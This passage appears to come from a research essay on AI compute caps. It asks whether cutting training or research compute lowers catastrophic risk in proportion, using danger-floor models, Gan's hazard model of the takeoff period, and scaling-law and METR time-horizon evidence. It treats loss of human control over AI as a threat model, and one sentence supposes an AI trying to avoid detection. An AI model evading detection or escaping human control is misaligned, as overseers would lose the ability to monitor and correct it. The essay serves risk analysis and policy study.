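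Learning more about the floor can therefore change the conclusion completely, and existing models might tell us something about it. In the log-uniform example, suppose experience with models trained on 5 × 10^26 FLOP had shown that this is too little compute to cause a catastrophe. The lowest possible danger threshold would rise from 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and halving compute from 10^27 FLOP would remove all of the modelled risk instead of 15 percent of it. This is the best case for proportionality in a model of this kind, and it supports freezing compute at a level that has proved safe.

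Cotra made a similar adjustment for transformative AI. She put almost no probability on a requirement below 10^23 FLOP, because developers had already used that much to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar cost only around $1 million, and companies would probably have spent far more if they had expected to get a transformative model. She also discounted requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller discounts towards the upper end. The adjustment removed about 30 percent of the probability in the lifetime anchor.

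A gradual discount helps the claim a little. If the distribution was flat before the discount, and the discount fades evenly on a logarithmic scale, the elasticity just above the lower end doubles to 2/ln(C/L). Small cuts then reduce risk at least in proportion when compute is up to about 7.4 times the lowest requirement, instead of 2.7 times.

Existing models are weaker evidence about where danger begins than about where economic transformation begins. Companies look hard for profitable uses of their models, so a transformative one would be difficult to overlook. But a model could be capable of helping with a catastrophe for some time before anyone used it for that. MIRI thought the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close to some dangerous capabilities, and that the available tests measured this poorly. It therefore set its limit well below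 the frontier. Better methods also lower the floor over time, so a level of compute that has proved safe may not stay safe.

### When the floor is not sharp

Real danger probably doesn't begin at an exact number of FLOP. Epoch AI used a more gradual threshold when it adjusted its forecast to account for transformative AI not having appeared at around 10^25 FLOP. It assumed that the yearly arrival rate of transformative AI rises with compute to the power 0.3. Cutting compute from the nominal requirement to a tenth of it would therefore only halve the rate. However, Epoch AI chose the exponent to smooth the adjustment and did not estimate it from data.

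Softening the floor can also support the claim. The simple model assumes that q, the chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe, is the same for every model above the floor. Bengio and colleagues would expect q to grow with compute, since a more capable system is harder to contain. If it does, its elasticity adds to that of P(T ≤ C). At 10^27 FLOP in the log-uniform example, q would need an elasticity of about 0.78 to bring the total to 1. It would then rise sixfold for every tenfold increase in compute, which can't continue for long because q is a probability. If q were 20 percent at 10^27 FLOP, it would have to be 120 percent at 10^28.

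Different disasters may also have different floors. If models in use today can already help someone make a biological weapon, the floor for that kind of misuse is below present compute, and a cut that keeps compute above that floor leaves the misuse risk unchanged. The floor for losing control of AI could be much higher. If halving compute removed 60 percent of the loss-of-control risk and none of the misuse risk, and the two risks were small and equal, the total risk would fall by only 30 percent.

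## Hazard models of slower AI development

In the danger-floor models, a compute cap below the floor prevents anyone from training the dangerous model. But a developer with half the research compute might build the same model some months later. In that case, the developer still passes through every dangerous stage, and total risk depends on what happens in the extra months.

### State hazard and step hazard

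In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger from a technology. State hazard is the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in use. It accumulates with time, because each month gives the model, or someone misusing it, another chance to cause a disaster. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It accumulates with the capability gained, however quickly developers gain it.

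Slower development increases cumulative state hazard but not step hazard. Suppose reaching some level of capability involves cumulative state and step hazards of 0.2 each. If developers spend twice as long at every stage, state hazard doubles to 0.4 and step hazard stays at 0.2, so the total rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make a similar distinction in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). According to Gan, they show that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk when staying at the current level of technology is not safe.

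A slowdown therefore reduces risk only if the extra time makes each stage safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this by adding safety research, which builds up knowledge that lowers both kinds of hazard. A slower lab is exposed to each model for longer, but it knows more about safety by the time it reaches the next one.

### Gan's equations

The model covers one AI lab, which divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder. At 1, AI outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan calls the time between them the takeoff period. Capability grows at

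pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the lab's total compute and x is the share it uses for capability research, so xK is its research compute. The exponent ε is the elasticity of the pace with respect to research compute. φ(F) is how much a model of capability F speeds up research, since better models help build their successors.

The monthly hazard is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the pace converts it to a monthly rate. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 (ln 2) to it halves both hazards. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so the model leaves out most deliberate misuse.

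Less research compute slows progress by less than one might expect. With Gan's elasticity of one half and six-month doubling of compute, research capacity, (xK)^ε, doubles every twelve months. At full speed the lab finishes in 18 months. On a scale where accumulated capacity after t months is 2^(t/12) − 1, it needs 1.83 units to finish. If the lab halves its research share, capacity accumulates at 1/√2 of the former rate, so it finishes when

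2^(t/12) − 1 = 1.83 × √2

That happens at month 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the main risk judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed most of the other inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
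|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Fall in later hazard from a month of ordinary safety research | 8.3% | Fitted to the same example |
| Elasticity of pace, ε | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Growth of total compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
| Compute shares at full speed | 50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers | Assumed |
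| Research speed at the end, for the same compute | 10 times the initial speed | Assumed |
| Split between state and step hazard | Half each at full speed | Assumed |

The AI Futures Project said it was "highly uncertain" about both how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI would be to control, and gave its figures "for the sake of example". Gan likewise presents the results as consequences of those judgments, not as estimates. Other forecasters put the risk much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100, and survey medians of 5 to 10 percent.

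Gan's estimate of how effective safety research is rests on an especially loose interpretation. The AI Futures Project's estimate falls from 75 to 40 percent under outside risk assessments. Gan treats that fall as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute stays fixed and safety research continues, and calculates how productive the research would have to be to cause it. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

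Gan also assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the second half of the capability range. The lab doesn't reach the midpoint of that range until month 15.1, so most of the danger falls in the last three months.

### Halving research compute, and cutting it tenfold

The most direct test of proportionality cuts the capability-research share and leaves everything else that affects risk alone. Safety research stays at 5 percent of compute, and the freed compute goes to customers. Gan doesn't report this case, but it follows from the equations in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Cumulative hazard is

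H = ∫ [h(F)/pace + k(F)] × e^(−at) dF

where the integral runs over capability from 0 to 1, t is the month in which the lab reaches capability F, and a is the monthly growth of safety knowledge, about 0.086. Dividing h(F) by the pace gives the state hazard that accumulates while the lab passes through a level of capability. The exponential is the protection from everything the lab has learned by then.

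The figures for the two cuts below are new and come from integrating these equations numerically. As a check, the same method reproduces Gan's published risk of 57.7 percent for a lab that raises its safety share to 14.8 percent by reducing its customers' share.

| Research share | Completion | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe | Highest probability the claim allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
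| 50% (full speed) | Month 18 | 1.39 | 75% | n/a |
| 25% (halved) | Month 22.1 | 1.08 | 65.9% | 37.5% |
| 5% (cut tenfold) | Month 33.1 | 0.52 | 40.4% | 7.5% |

Both cuts reduce risk, but by much less than proportionally. This is also true of cumulative hazard, which drops by 22 percent after the halving and 63 percent after the tenfold cut, whatever the initial risk. If the full-speed probability is 25 percent, for example, the cuts lower it to 20.0 and 10.2 percent, while proportional reductions would give 12.5 and 2.5 percent. For a very small cut from full speed, the elasticity is about 0.33 for hazard and 0.15 for probability.

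After the halving, the lab reaches the final stage with 4.1 more months of safety research completed, which lowers the hazard there by about 30 percent. The reduction is smaller at earlier stages because less delay has accumulated. Cumulative step hazard falls from 0.69 to 0.50, but state hazard falls only to 0.57 because the lab also spends longer at each level.

Constant cuts to the research share can't do much better in this scenario because total compute keeps growing. After a k-fold cut, the lab regains its original amount of research compute once total compute has grown k-fold. The cut therefore delays any milestone, compared with full speed, by at most the time that growth takes, which is six months for a halving. Safety research at the usual share needs about eight months to halve the hazard, so the delay is too short for the extra learning to halve the risk, even before counting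 the extra time exposed to the hazard.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the elasticity of hazard with respect to research compute:

elasticity ≤ (growth rate of safety knowledge)/(growth rate of compute)

In Gan's scenario the limit is 0.086/0.116, or about 0.75, so the claim fails for every constant cut of this kind. The limit doesn't depend on ε, the length of the takeoff period or the mix of state and step hazard, but it does assume that safety research is equally productive throughout.

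The claim could therefore hold only if safety research halved the hazard faster than compute doubled. Gan's assumptions are close to meeting that condition. If the 12-month pause had lowered risk to 30 percent instead of 40, the fitted learning rate would be 0.117 a month and the limit would be just above 1. Halving compute or cutting it tenfold would still reduce risk less than proportionally, because the actual reductions are smaller than the limit. Someone who thinks safety research is much more productive, or that compute will grow much more slowly, could reasonably expect a larger effect.

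### Risk postponed and risk avoided

The choice of period can reverse the result. The table follows each lab until it finishes, but the period could instead be the 18 months a full-speed lab would take to finish.

At month 18, a lab with half the research share is 44 percent of the way through the capability range. By the same calculation, its probability of having caused a catastrophe is about 22 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. After a tenfold cut, the probability is about 6 percent. Over this period, both probabilities are lower than they would be if risk fell in proportion to compute.

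The lab with a twofold cut exceeds its limit of 37.5 percent at about month 20, and the lab with a tenfold cut exceeds its limit of 7.5 percent at about month 21. Both then continue into the most dangerous part of the takeoff period, so most of the risk reduction at month 18 was only a delay.

Postponing a risk can still be worthwhile, since people may use the extra time in ways the model leaves out, such as agreeing to stop before the most dangerous stage. But a forecast that ends before the slower lab reaches the same capability will overstate how much the cut reduces risk. Anyone who claims a benefit from slowing down should state whether it applies to a fixed period or to all of development up to a given capability.

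### If safety research achieves nothing

In Gan's model, unlike the danger-floor models, less compute can increase risk. Under Proposition 7 of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lower constant research share raises the total hazard of the takeoff period if safety research produces no protection and state hazard is above zero over some range of capability.

The proof considers two kinds of hazard. Step hazard, which comes from gaining capability, stays the same because the slower lab gains the same capability. State hazard, which builds up with time spent at each stage, rises because the lab takes longer over every stage. Without new safety knowledge to make those stages less dangerous, total hazard has to rise.

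Gan illustrates this with a cut in the research share from 50 to 7.7 percent, which delays completion from month 18 to month 30. The probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 80.4 percent. Integrating the equations shows that the increase comes from state hazard, which rises from 0.69 to 0.93, while step hazard stays at 0.69. Halving the research share would raise the probability to about 77 percent.

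The result also holds when safety research is weak but not useless. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan examines a lab that gives 14.8 percent of its compute to safety. With the underlying hazards held fixed, a small cut in capability research raises risk if the productivity of safety research is less than 16.3 percent of its fitted value.

So whether slower development raises or lowers risk, and by how much, depends on a number that nobody knows. To consider an increase the most likely outcome, someone would have to believe both that safety research is far weaker than Gan's baseline and that models already in use pose a real danger of loss of control. If current models pose almost no such danger, waiting adds little risk even if safety research achieves nothing.

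### Moving the freed compute to safety

Many proposals, such as the AI Futures Project's minimum compute shares for customers and safety work, would cut capability research and expand safety research together. Gan calls such minimums compute floors and tests them in ten versions of the safety technology. These differ in how productive safety research is, how well its lessons carry over to stronger models, whether it also advances capability, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period. Across the ten, floors lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points.

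The upper end of that range would satisfy the proportionality claim for a fairly deep cut, but it doesn't measure the effect of the cut alone. In the baseline, the floors raise the safety share from 5 to 25 percent as well as cutting capability research to 7.7 percent. Gan also adjusts the floors in each version to use a full year of permitted delay, so the size of the cut varies too.

The equations make it possible to separate the two changes in the baseline. The last three rows are again a new calculation.

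| Policy | Research share | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 75% |
| Research cut only | 7.7% | 5% | 47% |
| More safety research only | 50% | 25% | 46% |
| Both | 7.7% | 25% | 16% |

Each change removes a little over a third of the risk, and together they remove almost four fifths. The cut is 6.5-fold, so for the claim to hold, the remaining risk could be at most 11.6 percent. Even the combined policy leaves a higher risk than that.

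A milder policy satisfies the proportional claim. If the lab halves capability research and gives all the freed compute to safety, the safety share rises to 30 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 29 percent, below the 37.5 percent that the claim allows. But most of the reduction comes from the extra safety work, because raising the safety share to 30 percent by taking compute from customers, with no cut in capability research, would bring the probability down to about 42 percent.

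Gan finds a similar division for small changes. At the allocation with 14.8 percent for safety, about four fifths of the benefit of moving compute from capability to safety research comes from the additional safety research, and one fifth from slower progress. A government that only caps capability compute should not expect the same benefit as one that also moves compute to safety research.

Redirecting compute to safety research may be hard to enforce. The AI Futures Project expects that most research will mix safety with capability, and that regulators will struggle to tell them apart. Its proposal requires companies to publish their safety work, which should discourage cheating, because a company that used its safety compute for capability research would share the benefits with its competitors. In modelling the proposal, the group still assumed that safety research would advance capability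 as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research. A nominal limit of 5 percent would then work like a limit of 10 percent, and the cut from Gan's starting share would be fivefold instead of tenfold.

### When the slowdown happens

The AI Futures Project sets out four ways to slow development, roughly in order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The second is the set of minimum shares. The third would bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until, say, nine months after it finished training. The fourth would cap the risk itself, as judged by outside assessors, at perhaps 1 percent per company per month.

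The group prefers the last option if governments can carry it out well, partly because a fixed share of compute slows progress at the wrong time, adding most of the delay while AI is still relatively weak. In Gan's equations, most of the delay also comes early. When a lab halves its research share, about 3.7 of the 4.1 months of delay accumulate before it is halfway through the capability range. By the final stage, it is advancing about 90 percent as fast as a full-speed lab would at that stage.

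There is more disagreement about whether early delay is a mistake. The AI Futures Project wants the extra time late, when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, early time is more valuable because lessons learned early make every later stage safer. Waiting early also adds little risk because the existing model is weak, whereas waiting late means spending months alongside a model that is already dangerous.

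The timing of a compute cut can greatly affect how much risk it removes. A cap that freezes research compute at its initial amount cuts nothing on the first day and more every month after, so it slows the later stages most. With safety research unchanged, Gan's equations put completion at month 31.7 and the probability of catastrophe at 63 percent. At completion, the lab has only about one 39th of the research compute it would have had without the cap. Yet the cap removes barely more risk than halving the research share from the start, which delays completion by only 4.1 months.

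Using only older models for research also slows the later stages most. Gan studies this option with a 21-month lag. It raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. Across the ten versions, its effect ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall.

This disagreement depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive and whether early lessons stay useful. In Gan's baseline, research productivity is constant and knowledge keeps its full value. If productivity triples over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time for a year-long pause moves from the start to about month 9. Those conditions make the AI Futures Project's preference for late delay more plausible and weaken the case for a constant cut in compute, which adds most of its delay early.

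### Assumptions that could change the answer

Gan's model may understate the benefit of going slowly because it makes step hazard proportional to the pace. A lab that rushes might skip tests or miss warning signs, making the same gain in capability more dangerous. This would strengthen the case for a cut, but in this scenario the effect would have to be very strong for risk to fall in proportion to compute. Even if monthly step hazard rose with the square of the pace, the elasticity of hazard could not exceed 0.75.

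The model also assumes that the danger ends at completion, because a highly capable AI still under control could help keep its successors under control. If the danger continues after completion, a slower lab benefits from entering that period with more safety knowledge. The same limit of 0.75 applies to this benefit, since it comes from the same extra months of learning.

In the model, safety learning depends on the share of compute that a lab devotes to it, not the amount, so the model is better suited to limits on capability research than to limits on hardware. Halving a lab's chips would leave safety learning unchanged in the baseline, but real safety researchers would probably have fewer experiments to learn from. A hardware cap could therefore reduce risk less than the model implies. Gan also assumes that total compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules. A lab that must limit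 the share of compute it devotes to capability research might buy more chips, which would undo part of the cut.

The most important assumption for a strict cap is that the lab always reaches the final level of capability. A limit on the research share allows this because the permitted compute keeps growing, but an absolute limit on each training run might not. If developers can't reach the most dangerous stages with the permitted compute, they avoid both the step hazard of getting there and the state hazard of staying there, and the danger-floor models describe that case better. Which kind of model applies depends on how much capability an absolute cap removes, and for how long.

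## Scaling experiments: how much capability a compute cut removes

Researchers have partly measured how much capability a cap on training runs removes by training families of models that differ mostly in training compute. The results cover how compute affects loss and how loss relates to capability, which are the middle steps between a compute cap and catastrophic risk.

### From compute to loss

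A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent. To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measure each one's loss on text held back from training. They estimate each run's compute as about six operations per parameter per training token. They then plot the lowest loss at each amount of compute, with both axes on logarithmic scales. If the points form a straight line, the relationship is a power law.

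Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss was proportional to compute^(−0.050). Under this power law, the percentage rise in loss depends only on the percentage cut in compute, whatever the starting point. Halving compute raises loss by about 3.5 percent (a factor of 2^0.05), a tenfold cut raises it by 12 percent, and a cut of about a millionfold doubles it.

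Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a different equation:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

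The two teams also disagreed about how to spend extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with a tenfold larger budget to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for every model, which made shorter runs look less effective than they could be. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to the earlier result by copying that schedule and batch size.

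To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an older model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. So two developers under the same compute cap can end up with quite different models, depending on how well they divide their compute between model size and training data.

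*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart and found that the published Chinchilla equation fitted them badly, because the fitting software had stopped too early and rounding had distorted an exponent. The corrected equation still supports growing parameters and data equally. It implies that reducible loss is proportional to compute^(−0.18) when developers divide compute optimally between the two. The table shows the effect of a compute cut under each fit.

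| Measure | Rise after halving compute | Rise after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss, Kaplan and colleagues | 3.5% | 12% |
| Reducible loss, Besiroglu and colleagues | 13% | 51% |
| Total loss at Chinchilla's scale, Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The last two rows describe the same models. At Chinchilla's scale the floor accounts for about 92 percent of the loss, so a large change in the reducible part barely changes the total loss.

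Other researchers have reproduced the equal-growth rule, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as robust to sizable perturbations. The exact equation is less settled. A revised equation in *Skaling* (2026) reduced the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds on one set of training runs, but it made little difference to the farthest extrapolation. Theory doesn't yet determine the equation either. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer what they call the first theory to predict the exponents for models trained on real text, but it covers only cases where data is the limit.

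Applying these equations to frontier models requires extrapolating a long way. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used training runs of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took more than 100,000 times as much compute.

### Why a small change in loss can matter a lot

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with whether a model can complete a difficult task. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use a simple model to connect the two. If a task requires n correct tokens and the loss on each is ℓ, the chance of getting all of them right is about

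success rate = e^(−nℓ)

The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true, but find that the formula reproduces the general pattern in real results.

Suppose ℓ is 0.05, so the model gets each token right about 95 percent of the time, and suppose that halving compute raises ℓ by 13 percent, the same increase as for the reducible loss in the table. For an answer of 5 tokens, the success rate falls from 78 to 75 percent. For an answer of 100 tokens, it falls by almost half, from 0.67 to 0.35 percent.

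Under these assumptions, the elasticity of the success rate s with respect to compute is 0.18 × ln(1/s). It reaches 1 only when s falls to about 0.4 percent, so cutting compute reduces success in proportion only on tasks the model almost never completes. The reduction is much smaller on tasks the model completes fairly often, with an elasticity of about 0.12 when it succeeds half the time.

In an example from *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 percent on a benchmark, one with 13 billion scored 8 percent and one with 175 billion scored 80 percent. If compute grew in line with size, as it did in many model families of the time, the first step multiplied compute by about 2 and accuracy by 8. The second step multiplied compute by about 13 and accuracy by only 10, although it looks far more dramatic on a chart.

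### Whether abilities appear abruptly

Results like these started a long dispute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones, and listed dozens of examples. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even when trained with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Google's PaLM did better when trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

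If dangerous abilities appear this way, each has its own danger floor, but that floor can move. Wei and colleagues saw abilities appear at scales from about 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same ability could appear at different scales in different model families. GPT-3's arithmetic, for example, jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while LaMDA's jumped at about 10^23. Wei and colleagues also warned that better training data could lower these thresholds.

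Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the abruptness usually comes from how researchers score the answers. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance, which the original tests had too few questions to detect.

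Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They agreed that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, but pointed out that abrupt gains also appeared on classification tasks, where partial credit is not the issue. Wei later replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the criticism doesn't convincingly debunk emergence.

All-or-nothing scoring may be the right kind for catastrophic risk. A plan that needs a hundred correct steps can fail because of one mistake, and the 99 correct steps then harm nobody. If AI improves smoothly at each step, the danger would be easier to forecast, but the chance of completing the whole plan could still rise steeply.

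Later experiments support parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even with partial credit. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that chance plays a large role in whether a model gains an ability. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add longer numbers than it had seen in training and one that mostly couldn't. The share in the successful group grew gradually with size, even where the most common result jumped.

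Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split when they partly reset and retrained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model 80 times. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions and others didn't, while copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned reliably. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced such jumps in ability to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to use for a prediction. When they copied the learned attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared early. Their language models had at most 410 million parameters, so nobody knows whether frontier models acquire abilities in the same way.

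If more compute raises the chance that a training run produces a given ability, a per-run cap lowers that chance, but the number of runs also matters. Suppose a full-size run has a 20 percent chance of producing a dangerous ability and a half-size run has a 10 percent chance. Under the cap, a developer could use the same total compute for two half-size runs, which would have a 19 percent chance of producing the ability at least once. The cap would barely reduce the overall risk from that developer.

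### Broad measures of capability

Individual tests are poor guides to how compute affects overall capability. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes in the experimental setup could reverse or remove the trend. Loss is a better guide when the training data stay the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), it then corresponds to capability even when model size and design change.

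Combining many tests gives a steadier picture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale and fits the equation

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k is estimated from families of models trained with the same recipe, and the intercept b rises as recipes improve. Under this equation, halving compute lowers capability by the same number of points whether the model is weak or strong. A percentage fall in capability means little on such a scale. For a compute cut to reduce risk at least in proportion, risk would have to at least double each time capability rose by the number of points gained from doubling compute.

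*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses a similar relationship for benchmark scores, in which halving compute divides the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. It finds that compute is the largest source of progress at the frontier, ahead of better methods. But the analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because no data were available on how much compute they use to do this.

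The newest models are even harder to place on these curves, because there appear to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models released in 2026. Outsiders therefore can't check whether frontier capability still responds to training compute as it did in earlier models.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Measuring capability in hours of work avoids the problem of arbitrary scales. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human would need. (It is unrelated to the training horizon in Cotra's forecasts.) METR has used this measure mainly for software tasks, and the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

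Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly. They assume that time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of methods, and that developers improve their methods by running experiments, which also take compute. As good ideas become harder to find, methods can keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. In the long run this gives

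growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Research compute covers both training and experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues assume keep constant shares of the total. In their model, γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from a 1% increase in training compute when methods stay the same. λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up the discovery of better methods, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. Since time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the theory implies that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of research compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizon.

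The theory also predicts that, within a family of models built with the same methods, time horizon plotted against compute should form a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two open model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

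A single slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation among 30 data points within each combination of model family and benchmark. The trend levelled off for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same data, which was too little for the largest ones. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9 percent. The estimated slope was 0.454, from data covering about four orders of magnitude in compute.

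With that slope, halving training compute would leave 73 percent of the time horizon, so a ten-hour horizon would become 7.3 hours. A tenfold cut would leave 35 percent, or 3.5 hours. A 500-fold cut, from the estimate for Grok 4 to MIRI's treaty limit, would leave about 6 percent, compared with 0.2 percent if the horizon fell in proportion to compute. Halving the time horizon would require cutting training compute about 4.6-fold.

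These losses can also be expressed as delays. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, halving compute delays progress by about three months and a tenfold cut delays it by about eleven. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the delays are about two and six months.

The slope understates the effect of a cap on all research compute, because the cap would also slow the improvement of methods. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate. In their theory, this makes the long-run elasticity of time horizon with respect to research compute about 1. If a cap kept research compute at half its uncapped level, the time horizon would eventually be about half its uncapped level too.

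That result depends on the assumption that only experiments improve methods. In another version, Whitfill and colleagues give human researchers about two thirds of the weight and experimental compute one third. Halving compute growth then lowers time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, because the number of researchers keeps growing. The same inputs imply a long-run elasticity of about 0.6 for a compute cut that leaves staffing unchanged. The second and third rows below follow from these two versions of the theory.

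| What the cap cuts | Elasticity of time horizon | Horizon left after halving | Horizon left after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, with methods unchanged | 0.45 | 73% | 35% |
| All research compute, with staff unchanged | about 0.6 | 66% | 25% |
| All research compute, if only compute improves methods | about 1 | about 50% | about 10% |

The last row comes closest of the capability evidence to supporting proportionality. It describes a lasting cut after methods have had time to fall behind, and it relies on a theory that attributes all progress in methods to compute. The measured slope, which doesn't depend on that assumption, is less than half as large.

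If a government halves research compute once and then lets it grow as before, the time horizon falls behind but eventually grows at its old rate. If the government instead halves compute's growth rate, the gap keeps widening. For example, if compute and time horizon would both have doubled every seven months, halving the growth rate makes each double every 14 months. After 28 months, both are at a quarter of the level they would otherwise have reached.

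Whitfill and colleagues used the theory to forecast the effect of a slowdown in compute growth that might happen even without a cap. OpenAI projected that its compute would grow at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. On this path, a one-month time horizon at a 50 percent success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, the same milestone arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

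Those dates could be wrong in either direction. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past compute from tax filings and spending data, and had to guess some details about its chips. They also assumed that AI systems won't take over enough of the research to speed up progress without more compute. If they do, slower compute growth would delay progress less than the paper predicts.

The levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data could make a slowdown in compute growth more effective at delaying milestones. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the slope to fall as compute rises, the delay to a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven, since each further gain needed more compute. But a flatter curve also means that a moderate one-time cut from the frontier removes less capability. With only two model families, Whitfill and colleagues do not consider their test decisive.

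### From time horizon to risk

Time horizon measures how much work a model can do, not how likely a catastrophe is, so even if a compute cut shortened time horizon in exact proportion, that would not show whether risk falls in proportion too. METR (2026) cautions that people can't necessarily hand over tasks as long as a model's 50 percent time horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more. An attacker who can try many times might need a much lower success rate, and an AI trying to avoid detection might need a higher one.

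If risk is proportional to time horizon raised to some power m, the slope implies that the elasticity of risk with respect to training compute is 0.454 × m. Risk then falls at least in proportion to compute only if m is at least 2.2, which means that doubling the time horizon multiplies risk by at least 4.6. For a lasting cut to all research compute, doubling the time horizon would have to multiply risk by about 3.2 if staffing stays the same, or by about 2 if only compute improves methods. Nobody has measured m, and it may differ between misuse and loss of control.

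## Tests of dangerous capability and behaviour

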